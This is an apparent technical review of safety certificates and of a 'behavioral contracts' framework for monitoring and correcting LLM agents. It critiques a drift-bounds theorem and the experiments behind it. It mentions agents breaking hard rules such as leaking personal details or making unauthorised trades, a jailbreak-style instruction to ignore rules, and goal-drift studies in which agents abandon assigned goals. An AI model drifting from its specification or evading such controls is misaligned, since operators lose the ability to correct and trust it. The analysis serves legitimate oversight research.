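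Software turns each proposal into a list of inequalities. Some go to a solver, which searches for a state that violates the inequality and can sometimes prove that none exists. Others go to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The language model also writes the Lean proof, and gets the error messages back when an attempt fails. It cannot change the statement to be proved, and the software rejects any proof with a gap or an added axiom, so a wrong proof cannot produce a false certificate.

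In one of their examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. Positive values mean safe here, the reverse of the earlier convention. The solver confirmed that the controller respects its limits and that the function is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. It timed out on the last inequality, which contains a cosine and requires the function to increase over time at every point on the circle. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof, which shows that the function increases at a rate of at least 0.3 there, so no trajectory can cross the circle from the inside.

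Cao and colleagues tried LLM2Cert on 105 systems, and it certified 81, 63 of them without feedback. Lean mattered most for formulas with terms such as sines and exponentials. Given all 81 finished certificates, the solver alone confirmed all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40.

The comparison with five older tools shows that a certificate a tool reports as "verified" may not meet the exact conditions. Those tools could handle 51 of the systems and certified 19 under their own conditions, which in some cases left out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accepted an approximate answer. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed a check against the exact conditions. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51 systems.

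### When a certificate must exist

LLM2Cert left 24 systems unresolved, mostly because it ran out of time, and the older tools certified two systems that it could not. Failing to find a certificate therefore does not prove that a system is unsafe. Proving that requires other evidence, such as a trajectory that leaves the region or a lower bound on the exit probability.

Converse theorems state when a certificate must exist. For exit probabilities, let V(x) be the probability that a system starting at x ever leaves the region, and set V = 1 outside. Inside the region, the chance of leaving equals the average chance after the next step, so E[V'] = V. V is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality with λ = 1 bounds the exit probability by V(x₀), which equals that probability. With normal noise and a bounded region, the exit probability is 1.

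The other claims have similar constructions. For a finite session, the probability of leaving within the remaining t steps is an exact certificate if V is allowed to depend on t. A single V that doesn't depend on t, with a fixed allowance b per step, is easier to find but usually more conservative. For arrival, let V be the average number of steps to the target. After one step, the average number remaining is one lower, so E[V'] = V − 1, and V is a ranking function whenever it is finite.

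These constructions do not help much with the search, because writing V down requires already knowing the probability or time that the certificate is meant to bound. They also don't guarantee that V has a convenient formula. Lechner and colleagues point out that some simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and Cao and colleagues take one of their test systems from a 2026 paper about one such system with only two state variables.

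Neural networks are more flexible. If a continuous ranking function with constant ε exists on a closed and bounded set, any network within ε/4 of it on that set satisfies the same inequality with constant ε/2. A large enough network can come that close, but this gives no bound on its size and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Checking the network on a fine enough grid may also take too much computation.

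### Dimension and errors in the model

The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues used a grid with τ = 0.01 on a set of radius 0.5. Covering such a set in d dimensions takes at least 50^d points, which is 2,500 for two variables, 6.25 million for four and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Splitting boxes only where necessary saves work, but each split produces 2^d smaller boxes, or 1,024 in ten dimensions.

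A certificate written as a formula can be checked without a grid, because a solver or a proof can cover all states at once. LLM2Cert certified 8 of 14 newly constructed systems with five to ten state variables. Cao and colleagues leave systems with random disturbances to future work.

All these proofs also need the transition law, and they hold only if any errors in it are small. If the true next state can differ from the predicted one by up to η, E[V'] changes by at most L_Vη, so V remains a ranking supermartingale as long as L_Vη is below ε. The grid proof gave ε = 0.018 for the behaviour score. If the constant in the rule is really 0.11 instead of 0.10, the score still decreases on average when it is outside the target. But the target is no longer forward invariant, because a score of 0.75 can now move to 0.6 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.76. An engineer can measure a pendulum well enough to allow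 for such errors, but a language-model agent has no known transition law to correct.

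## The drift bounds theorem for agents under contract

The agent's transition law is missing, so Bhardwaj assumes an equation for the drift score D. He then uses a Lyapunov function to prove a bound on D and calls the result the drift bounds theorem. The mathematics is mostly sound, but the bound applies to a single late moment, and the equation is not derived from the agent.

### The contract

The framework adapts "design by contract", a method in which programmers attach to each piece of code the conditions that must hold before, during and after it runs. A contract for an agent has four parts:

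- Preconditions must be true before the session starts.
- Invariants are rules about states, for example that no reply contains a client's personal details.
- Governance constraints are rules about actions, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden tools.
- Recovery assigns a short sequence of corrective actions to a broken rule.

Invariants and governance constraints can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract. The agent may break a soft rule, such as one requiring a professional tone, as long as it complies again soon enough. Recovery applies only to soft rules. If the contract lists no remedy, the software reports a failure and hands the problem to a human operator or a supervising program.

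Bhardwaj also built AgentAssert, a library that checks the rules at every turn. Its remedies range from adding a reminder to the prompt, to reducing the agent's autonomy, to ending the session. But by default it only sends a notification when the agent breaks a soft rule, so whoever deploys the agent has to write the code that corrects it.

### (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

Even a well-behaved agent will sometimes break a soft rule. Bhardwaj therefore defines compliance in terms of probabilities. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent satisfies at step t. Given that the preconditions hold, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if

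1. with probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step from 0 to T, and
2. with probability at least p, every time C_soft(t) falls below 1 − δ it returns to 1 − δ or above within k steps, and before the session ends.

Suppose the adviser has ten soft rules, and the operator chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The adviser may then break one soft rule at a time indefinitely. If it breaks two, it has three turns to repair at least one of them.

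The first condition is a path claim, because it limits the probability of any hard violation during the session to 1 − p. The second condition still allows an adviser to break two soft rules for three turns, comply for one turn, and repeat the pattern until the session ends. Bhardwaj also translates both conditions into a formal logic that has verification software, but using the software would first require approximating the agent by a finite Markov model.

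He argues that recovery changes how compliance decays with session length. Suppose the agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of other steps, and recovery repairs a violation with probability r. Without recovery, the agent complies throughout T steps with probability q^T. With recovery, the probability that it repairs every violation is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the first figure is 37 per cent and the second is 95 per cent. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only the lower bound is linear. If all these events are independent, the exact probability is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T, which still decays exponentially but reaches 37 per cent after 2,000 steps instead of 100. Recovery therefore allows a session twenty times longer for the same risk, provided that one lapse doesn't make the next more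 likely. This condition may well fail for an agent that builds on its own earlier output.

### The drift score

The score D combines two measurements. One is the weighted share of rules that the agent is currently breaking. The other compares the agent's recent actions with a reference distribution, which the operator records in a calibration session where the agent behaved well. In full,

D = w_c × (share of rules broken) + w_d × JSD(P, Q),

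where P is the distribution of actions over a sliding window, Q is the reference, and the weights add up to 1. Bhardwaj withheld the default weights in February 2026 because of a patent claim. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which he wrote with two co-authors in August after withdrawing the claim, gives them as 0.6 and 0.4.

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, let M be the average of P and Q. The divergence is then

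JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) over all types of action a. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

Suppose half of the adviser's actions during calibration were database look-ups and half were replies. If it then only replies, the divergence is 0.31. If it also breaks one of ten equally weighted rules, then D = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.18. The divergence is meant to give early warning, since the mix of actions may change before the agent breaks any rule.

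The two papers apply the theorem to different quantities. In the first, the definition that introduces the equation for D uses only the divergence, while *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies the same equation to the weighted score. For example, an adviser that drops every disclosure but keeps its usual mix of look-ups and replies has a divergence of zero, although it breaks a rule with every recommendation. The equation's constants, if measured for one version of D, would therefore not carry over to the other.

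### The equation and the proof

The equation is

dD = (α − γD)dt + σ dW,

where α, γ and σ are positive constants. Over a short time dt, D rises by α dt because of the agent's natural tendency to depart from its specification, and falls by γD dt because of enforcement. It also receives a random push, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ² dt. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The further D rises, the harder enforcement pulls it back, and the two effects balance at D = α/γ. Bhardwaj interprets alignment training as a way to lower α and contracts as a way to raise γ, the recovery rate.

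The proof starts with the deviation from the balance point, e = D − α/γ. Substituting it into the equation removes α:

de = −γe dt + σ dW.

The Lyapunov function is V = e². Over a short time, V changes by

−2γe² dt + 2σe dW + σ²(dW)²,

plus terms too small to matter. The middle term averages zero and (dW)² averages dt. The average of V therefore obeys

dE[V]/dt = −2γE[V] + σ².

This is a continuous-time version of the Foster–Lyapunov condition, with an equality in place of the inequality. Its solution is

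E[V(t)] = V(0)e^(−2γt) + (σ²/2γ)(1 − e^(−2γt)).

The influence of the starting point fades exponentially, and the average squared deviation tends to σ²/2γ. Averaging the equation for e shows that the mean of D tends to α/γ. Because the equation is linear and the noise is normal, the long-run distribution of D is also normal, with mean α/γ and variance σ²/2γ. A standard normal variable exceeds z with probability at most exp(−z²/2), so at a late moment

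P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²) for any η > 0.

Suppose, with hypothetical values, that α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.03, with time counted in turns. The long-run mean is then 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.047. If the operator can tolerate scores up to 0.25, then η = 0.15, and the probability that D exceeds the limit at a given late time is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The exact normal probability is just under 0.1 per cent. An agent that starts at D = 0 has an average score of 0.07 after six turns and 0.09 after twelve.

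Bhardwaj warns that the tail bound may be too optimistic in short sessions, before D has settled into its long-run distribution. This can happen if D starts high. If D starts at zero, its mean and variance stay below their long-run values, so the bound holds from the first turn.

He also writes that a higher γ "quadratically" reduces the spread of D, which overstates the benefit. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√γ, so halving it takes four times the recovery rate.

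### Choosing the recovery rate

The theorem's last part converts the tail bound into a rule for choosing γ. The operator picks a limit Dmax and a tolerated probability ε of exceeding it at a late moment. Setting η = Dmax − α/γ and making the bound equal to ε gives

(γDmax − α)² = σ² ln(1/ε) γ,

which is a quadratic equation in γ. For Dmax = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, its roots are about 0.033 and 0.193. The smaller root would put the mean of D at 0.60, far above the limit, so the operator needs γ to be at least 0.193.

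Bhardwaj adds a simplified version for small noise:

γ ≳ α/Dmax + σ√(2 ln(1/ε))/(2Dmax).

The second term has the wrong units. Since D is a pure number, γ and α are rates per turn, but σ is measured per square root of a turn, so the required γ depends on the unit of time. If we count time in turns, the simplified rule gives γ = 0.26. If each turn contains ten tool calls and we count those instead, the rule gives 0.66 per turn for the same agent. If we count in blocks of 100 turns, it gives only 0.098 per turn, and at that rate D would be above 0.25 about a quarter of the time instead of 1 per cent.

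The correct approximation follows from the quadratic. When the noise is small, γ is close to α/Dmax, and putting that value on the right-hand side gives

γ ≈ α/Dmax + σ√(α ln(1/ε)/Dmax³).

If σ is reduced to 0.003, this formula gives 0.0873, compared with 0.0876 from the exact rule and 0.098 from the simplified rule. At σ = 0.03 the noise is too large for any such shortcut, and the corrected formula gives 0.153, well below 0.193, so operators should solve the quadratic instead. The simplified rule's error matters because Bhardwaj recommends the rule for deciding how aggressive a contract's remedies should be. The restated theorem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* omits the design rule.

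Both papers put more emphasis on a simpler criterion, that γ exceeds α. This guarantees only that the long-run mean of D is below 1. But D lies between 0 and 1 by definition, so its mean can never exceed 1. An agent with α = 0.19 and γ = 0.2 meets the criterion with a mean D of 0.95.

### How long until the limit is crossed

The tail bound covers only the probability that the modelled score is beyond a limit at any one time, once the score has reached its stationary distribution. As in the earlier examples with normal noise, the score is certain to cross any limit eventually.

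The equation also determines how long this takes on average. Let u be the distance of D above its mean in standard deviations, and let m(u) be the average time until D first reaches the limit, h standard deviations above the mean. As time passes, the average time remaining must fall by one turn per turn, which gives

γm'' − γu m' = −1, with m(h) = 0.

Starting from the mean, the solution is

m(0) = (√(2π)/γ) ∫₀ʰ Φ(u) exp(u²/2) du,

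where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. In the example h = √10, or about 3.16, and numerical integration gives 670 turns. For distant limits, the integral is close to (1/γ)(√(2π)/h) exp(h²/2), which here gives 590.

Crossings of a distant limit are rare and come almost without memory, so the chance of at least one during a 100-turn session is about 14 per cent. That is twenty times the 0.7 per cent from the theorem. (If a monitor reads the score only once a turn, it misses brief excursions, and the average time until it first sees a crossing rises to roughly 2,000 turns.)

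The average time depends very strongly on γ. The table keeps α = 0.02, σ = 0.03 and the limit of 0.25.

| Recovery rate γ | Mean of D | Standard deviation | Chance of D > 0.25 at one late moment, at most | Average time to first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.133 | 0.055 | 10% | 88 turns |
| 0.193 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 1% | 490 turns |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.7% | 670 turns |
| 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 2 in 100 million | 57 million turns |

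The agent is certain to cross the boundary eventually, but this doesn't matter in practice if enforcement is strong enough, because no session lasts 57 million turns. However, an operator who believes γ is 0.20 when it is actually 0.15 will see the first crossing about eight times sooner than expected. Under the 99 per cent design rule, which sets γ = 0.193, the first crossing comes after an average of only 490 turns.

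This gap is a problem for the framework because (p, δ, k)-satisfaction is about whole sessions. Bhardwaj presents the design rule as a way for operators to find the recovery rate they need to meet such a specification, but no step in the theorem connects the two. The rule controls the chance of a high score at one moment, while the specification limits the chance of any hard violation during a session. Even a bound on D over the whole session would not establish that a low score rules out a serious violation.

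The same equation gives a path bound on D. With V = e², the average of V rises by at most σ² = 0.0009 per turn, and V is 0.15² = 0.0225 at the limit. Starting from the mean, the earlier T-step bound is therefore 0.04T, which gives no information after 25 turns. The exponential function V = exp(0.375u²) − 1, of the kind that Steinhardt and Tedrake use, gives a tighter bound. It rises on average by at most 0.165 per turn and is about 41.5 at the limit, so the chance that D moves 0.15 from its mean in either direction within 100 turns is at most 40 per cent. Unlike the theorem's result, this is an exit bound, but it relies just as heavily on the equation.

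### Where the pull comes from

Lechner and colleagues had to prove that V falls on average for their pendulum. In the drift bounds theorem, the fall follows from the term −γD, which Bhardwaj puts into the equation. He calls γ a "design-time knob" that operators adjust by checking rules more often or correcting violations more aggressively. But he gives no formula for calculating γ from a set of checks and remedies, and no argument that their effect is proportional to D.

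If AgentAssert only sends notifications, as it does by default, and nobody acts on them, enforcement does nothing to counter drift. The theorem would still apply to the equation, but γ would not describe anything the contract does. In Bhardwaj's tests, switching recovery off left the average score unchanged.

A real agent's score levelling off would not prove that the pull exists, because the score of an agent under no enforcement must also level off somewhere. With γ = 0 and α = 0.02, the mean of D would rise by 0.02 per turn and pass 1 after 50 turns, but the score cannot exceed 1. Attributing the levelling to a contract would require comparing agents with and without enforcement on the same score, or measuring how D changes after each correction. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* acknowledges that none of its experiments estimates α, γ or σ, and that γ > α is a theoretical statement.

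*Drift No More?* (2025), a study of language models in conversations over many turns, similarly assumes that the distance from an equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor λ < 1 each turn, apart from bounded noise and deliberate interventions. The paper calls its bound "illustrative rather than universal". The bound can't hold in every case, because it eventually becomes negative when the interventions outweigh the noise, and a distance can't be negative.

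*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) studies groups of agents that write to a shared memory. It assumes only that correction removes at least a proportion γ of the current error on average, while unscreened false content adds at most ν. This is still an assumption about the agents, but it is weaker than a complete equation for how the error moves. It implies that the long-run mean error is at most ν/γ, which has the same form as α/γ but doesn't require normal noise. The paper also proves a lower limit on the mean error when harmful content keeps entering the memory.

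### The defence of the model

Bhardwaj uses an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process because it is one of the few random processes of this kind with an exact solution, and because he considers its main defect negligible. The defect is that Gaussian noise can push D below zero, although a score cannot be negative. He argues that this will almost never happen in a well-designed contract, because the standard deviation is small compared with the mean.

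The second reason becomes weaker as enforcement improves. The standard deviation divided by the mean is

σ√γ/(√2 α),

which increases with γ. In the example the ratio is 0.47, and the modelled score is negative 1.8 per cent of the time. Raising γ to 1 brings the mean down to 0.02 but increases the ratio to 1.06, and the score is then negative 17 per cent of the time. The model is therefore least realistic for agents under the strictest control.

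If we repair it by pushing D back whenever D reaches zero, the long-run mean is higher than α/γ. At γ = 0.2 the mean is 0.102 instead of 0.100, and at γ = 1 it is 0.027 instead of 0.020. So α/γ is not an upper bound on the mean of a score that stays between 0 and 1.

The tail bound still holds after the repair because the normal tail above the mean is at most half of exp(−z²/2), and confining D to the range from 0 to 1 at most doubles that tail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* instead argues that confining D only removes probability from the upper tail. This is wrong, because confining D also moves some of the probability that was below zero into the upper tail.

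A more serious difficulty is that D changes continuously in the equation, whereas a single broken rule makes the weighted score jump. The contract in Bhardwaj's experiments has twelve rules, so with equal weights each new violation adds 0.05, more than the standard deviation of one turn's noise in the example.

The result changes if rare jumps replace the normal noise. In this example, a jump raises D by 0.3 once in 100 turns on average, and between jumps D follows a smooth equation with the same γ = 0.2. The constant push is 0.017 instead of 0.02, to allow for the average effect of the jumps. D has the same long-run mean (0.10) and variance (0.00225) as before, and it never becomes negative. But every jump carries D over the limit of 0.25, to about 0.385, and it takes three turns to come back. D is above the limit about 3 per cent of the time, more than four times what the tail bound allows,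 and the first crossing comes after about 100 turns on average instead of 670.

Only the part of the theorem that comes from V alone remains valid in this example. The average of V is 0.00225, so by Markov's inequality D is more than 0.15 from its mean with probability at most 0.00225/0.0225, or 10 per cent. The improvement from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent comes entirely from the assumption of normal noise, for which Bhardwaj offers no evidence beyond the fact that language models are random.

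A similar question is whether α, γ and σ stay constant throughout a session, as the theorem assumes. A new tool or a hostile user could raise α, and a longer transcript could lower γ by making the agent less responsive to reminders. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, credits the contract framework with first steps towards guarantees that degrade gracefully when operating conditions change, but says that a quantitative theorem about this is still missing.

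## What experiments show about bounded drift

Bhardwaj tested contracts on live models in 1,980 sessions. He reports that the contracts kept the drift score below 0.27, and the average scores did stay below that figure. But the longest sessions lasted only 12 turns, the scores rose in the second half, and he computed no drift score for agents without a contract.

### The financial adviser under test

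All the sessions used the same contract for a financial adviser, with twelve scored rules. The published figures imply that six are hard and six soft. The hard rules include bans on leaking personal details and making unauthorised trades, while the soft ones include rules on tone, confidence and cost. Each model ran 30 sessions per condition, attempting each of ten tasks three times. The tasks included retirement planning and debt consolidation.

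With a contract, the model's prompt included every rule. If a reply broke a soft rule, the software prompted the model once to correct it, and the corrected reply was scored instead of the original. Without a contract, the prompt gave the subject but not the rules, and the software requested no corrections. In both conditions GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each reply against all twelve rules at once.

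Bhardwaj ran four experiments:

- 420 sessions of six turns compared seven models with and without the contract.
- 240 sessions of twelve turns followed the drift score of four of these models.
- 720 sessions exposed the same four models to an attack at the third turn.
- 600 sessions of six turns switched off parts of the contract.

The seven models were Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-4 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may behave differently. The sessions were conversations about finance, and Bhardwaj leaves broader tests on tool-calling agents to future work.

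### What the score measured

The drift score is defined as a combination of the share of rules broken and a measure of change in the agent's mix of actions. In the six-turn comparison, however, the reported score equals the share of rules broken for all seven models, apart from rounding. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, satisfied 94.6 per cent of the hard rules and 81.9 per cent of the soft ones, so it broke 11.75 per cent of the twelve rules on average. Its reported drift is 0.117.

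With the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this match would require the change in the mix of actions to equal the share of broken rules for every model. It is much more likely that the second component, the change in the mix of actions, was not used. Bhardwaj nevertheless credits it with detecting shifts before the agent breaks a rule.

This makes the scores easy to read. A score of 0.083 means that the adviser is breaking one rule in twelve.

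### Drift over twelve turns

If the theorem's equation describes these agents, the score should climb towards a long-run level and stay near it. Bhardwaj fitted the corresponding curve,

D(t) = D* + (D₀ − D*)e^(−γt),

to each model's average scores, where D₀ is the starting score and D* the long-run level. R² is the share of the variation from turn to turn that the curve accounts for.

| Model | Mean score | Highest score at any turn | Recovery success | Fitted γ | Fitted D* | R² |
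|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 17% | 0.21 | 0.259 | 0.641 |

GPT-5.2 stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and reached 0.169 by turn 12. Given its mean of 0.109, the last four turns must have averaged about 0.16, so the number of broken rules rose from one to roughly two around turn 9. A rule about a running total, such as a cost limit, could cause this jump, but Bhardwaj does not break the violations down by rule.

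He reports that scores for all four models were stable at first and rose gradually in the second half. He takes this as confirmation of the theorem because no score reached the contract's alert threshold, whose value he does not give. But the scores were higher at the end than in the middle, so the results don't show them levelling off. Doubling the session from six turns to twelve multiplied soft violations by between 2.6 and 2.9 for three of the models, so only Llama's rate per turn did not rise. He describes the number of violations as growing roughly in line with session length, which would suggest a constant rate for every model.

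The fitted curves cannot distinguish a score that will level off from one that will keep growing, because twelve turns cover too little of the curve. With γ = 0.02, GPT-5.2 would cover only 21 per cent of the distance to its long-run level in that time, and Llama would cover 11 per cent. Such a short stretch is almost a straight line. If a score stayed at one level for eight turns and at a higher level for the next four, a straight line through those twelve points would have an R² of 0.67, close to the figure reported for GPT-5.2.

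The fitted values also conflict with the paper's headline claim that contracts bound drift "to D* < 0.27". D* is the symbol for the long-run level of drift, and Bhardwaj's fitted estimates of it are above 0.27 for three of the four models. Two of those estimates are exactly 0.500, which may be the upper limit he gave the fitting program. The 0.27 appears to be the highest value in the table, 0.264, rounded up.

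Some individual sessions must have scored above 0.264 if the score is the share of twelve equally weighted rules. Each session's score would then be a whole number of twelfths. None of the four highest scores is, so they must be averages over 30 sessions.

The fitted γ does not behave like a recovery rate. It is largest for Mistral, which recovered from 17 per cent of its violations, and ten times smaller for GPT-5.2, which recovered from all of its violations.

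### The missing comparison

Bhardwaj predicted that the drift score would keep growing without a contract, and that the gap between sessions with and without a contract would widen every turn. He did not test this, since he recorded no drift score for sessions without a contract, reasoning that they had no contract to measure drift against.

But he applied the contract's rules to the uncontracted transcripts afterwards to count violations, so the share of rules broken can be calculated for both conditions from his compliance figures for the six-turn sessions.

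| Model | Soft violations per session, with contract | Soft violations per session, without | Rules broken, with contract | Rules broken, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 8.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.50 | 0.30 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 0.03 | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 6.77 | 0.17 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.23 | 0.00 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.83 | 0.20 | 15.4% | 8.8% |
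| GPT-4o-mini | 5.57 | 0.00 | 7.7% | 0.4% |

Every model did better without the contract on the only part of the score that seems to have mattered. Soft violations also did not accumulate in the longer sessions without the contract; these sessions averaged between 0 and 0.67 violations over twelve turns.

### The "transparency effect"

Bhardwaj regards this difference in soft violations as his central finding and calls it the transparency effect. In his view, an uncontracted agent looks better only because nobody is checking it for violations, and the contract reveals them much as a test suite reveals bugs already in a program.

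The same evaluator also checked the uncontracted sessions against the same rules and found an average of 0.1 soft violations per session, compared with about 6 under contract, so this explanation doesn't fit the results. If the evaluator is reliable, the contracted agents followed the soft rules less well. A prompt full of regulatory rules might make an adviser stiffer or less helpful, for example, and the requests for corrections might make this worse.

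The scoring may also be faulty, as the figures for GPT-5.2 suggest. Only one set of whole numbers fits its mean of 6.07 and its reported effect size (the difference between the conditions divided by the typical spread): exactly six soft violations in 28 of the 30 contracted sessions, and seven in the other two. That is a nearly constant rate of about one per turn, and the model had none without the contract. A check that always failed in contracted sessions seems a likelier explanation than the model's behaviour.

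Some of the uncontracted figures are also inconsistent with each other. Llama has no soft violations, yet its soft compliance is 98.7 per cent instead of 100. Grok's compliance of 93.9 per cent implies about 2.2 violations per session, but the reported number is 0.17. Counts for each rule would probably explain these inconsistencies, but the paper gives only totals.

GPT-5.2 had a recovery success of 100 per cent but still ended up with about one soft violation per turn, even though corrected replies were supposed to replace the originals before scoring. The two figures are compatible if the contract tolerated one broken soft rule in six and "recovery" meant getting back to that level. The reported total of 2,520 model calls is exactly one per turn, so either it leaves out the corrective calls or there were none.

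### Switching recovery off

The 600-session experiment should have been the best test of γ, because one of its five conditions removed recovery and changed nothing else. If recovery lowers the score, the score should be higher without it.

Each of the four models had the same score in every condition, to three decimal places. Mistral scored 0.153 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.084. The number of soft violations did not change either. Mistral had 6.83 per session whether or not the software corrected it.

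The drift scores agree more closely across conditions than they should for independent sessions with a randomly sampling model, and Bhardwaj says that each condition had its own sessions. This makes it hard to conclude from the scores that recovery had no effect on drift. The agreement is especially odd in the condition with no rules, where GPT-5.2 had nothing to violate but still received 0.084, the score that corresponds to its violations under the full contract. Bhardwaj explains the agreement by saying that the score depends only on the mix of actions, but that does not fit with the scores matching the share of rules broken.

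The token counts suggest another explanation. The first experiment used about 24,500 tokens per session. This one used 3.11 million in total, which is only about 5,200 per session for 600 sessions of the same length. If there were instead 120 sessions, each scored in five ways, it would be about 25,900 per session. In that case, the experiment contains no information about what happens when recovery is off.

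Bhardwaj emphasises that his "reliability index", a weighted sum of compliance, drift, recovery and resistance to stress, falls by about 0.21 when recovery is removed. Compliance and drift stay the same, so the fall comes from the recovery term in the formula, not from a change in how the agents behaved.

### Hard rules and attacks

The contract did seem to help two models follow hard rules. Mistral's hard compliance rose from 83.8 to 88.2 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 91.4 to 94.6 per cent. The other five were already at 98.6 per cent or above and showed no significant change. Since the software logged hard violations but did not correct them, the improvement most likely came from telling the contracted models the rules.

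We can infer little about whole sessions from these averages. A single hard violation breaches the contract, and contracted Mistral averaged 4.23 per six-turn session, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93. The definition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction depends on the probability that a session has no hard violations, but Bhardwaj doesn't report how many sessions had none. He uses the reliability index in place of this probability when he illustrates how quickly a statistical test could certify each model.

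GPT-5.2 had no hard violations in its 30 contracted sessions, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent of sessions. The recommended level for safety-critical uses is a p of at least 0.99, where p is the probability that a session has no hard violation. Showing this at the same confidence would take about 300 sessions without a violation.

The attack experiment used three attacks: a direct instruction to ignore the rules, contradictory policy advice, and requests close to the limit of what the rules allow. Bhardwaj predicted that hard compliance would stay above 95 per cent under contract. It fell short in four of the twelve combinations of model and attack. The lowest figure was 91.1 per cent for Mistral, which was already at 90.6 per cent before the attack. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Llama under contradictory advice. GPT-5.2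 stayed at 100 per cent throughout. The results table gives no hard compliance for uncontracted agents under attack, so it doesn't show whether the contract made agents more resistant.

### Limitations of the contract experiments

Bhardwaj acknowledges several weaknesses. He tested one domain, with one prompt per task, at each model's default randomness setting. A six-turn session may be too short for the long-run results to apply. The agents in these tests had a working correction step, which the library does not supply by default. The rules also need inputs such as a tone score, which the operator must get from another program.

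He also qualifies the result of a benchmark of 200 synthetic sessions, in which the library detected every violation. The violations were already marked in the data the library read, so the benchmark shows that the software applies its rules consistently, but not that it can recognise a violation in real text.

A larger gap is the lack of evidence that the judge is reliable. The paper describes a study in which a financial expert and two language models would each assess 600 turns, with a target for agreement between them. It promises the results in its discussion section, but they appear nowhere in the paper. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own replies, and the study was meant to check whether it favoured them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* replaces the judge with deterministic code in its own experiments, but this does not validate the earlier scores.

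The cloud service's default content filter also blocked 40 to 60 per cent of legitimate sessions, apparently because the contract contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the contract's wording.

### Evidence of levelling off in dialogue

*Drift No More?* offers better evidence that drift can level off, because it measures the same quantity with and without an intervention. It compares three small or mid-sized open models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which knew the original goal. At each turn, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the open model's next-word probabilities and GPT-4.1's.

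In one task, the models had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated without a sustained rise, around 17.5 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 15 for the larger. In a second task, the models played customers shopping or booking flights, and the divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow band.

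The researchers then regressed the change in divergence at each turn on the current divergence. A negative slope means that high divergence tends to fall, which they interpret as a restoring force. In Bhardwaj's equation, the slope would correspond roughly to −γ.

However, noise in the measurements also produces a negative slope, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. If the true divergence wanders at random and measurement noise makes up a third of the variance of the readings, the slope is −1/3 even though nothing pulls the divergence back. The flat trajectories are stronger evidence than the regression, but they cover only eight to ten turns.

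Reminders of the goal lowered the divergence by up to 30 per cent. For the smaller Llama model, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some cases the divergence rose again after a reminder. These results still support corrective prompts more directly than anything in the contract experiments does. However, the researchers inserted the reminders at fixed turns, so the results do not show that correction becomes stronger as drift grows, which the term −γD assumes.

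The absolute level of the divergence is hard to interpret. Llama and GPT-4.1 assign different probabilities to words even when both follow the instructions, so much of the 17.5 may be unrelated to drift. A stable divergence also doesn't mean that a model is following its rules. The researchers study the loss of information from a conversation, which they distinguish from departures from intended policies or values.

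### Goal drift in longer runs

Studies of longer runs give less reason to expect agents to return to the specification. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) describes experiments that gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. They also showed signs of becoming more likely to copy patterns from their context as it grew, which casts doubt on the theorem's assumption that α and γ are constant.

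*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models drift much less than earlier ones, at least when their history contains no earlier drift. In a simulated stock market, agents instructed to maximise a hedge fund's profits largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

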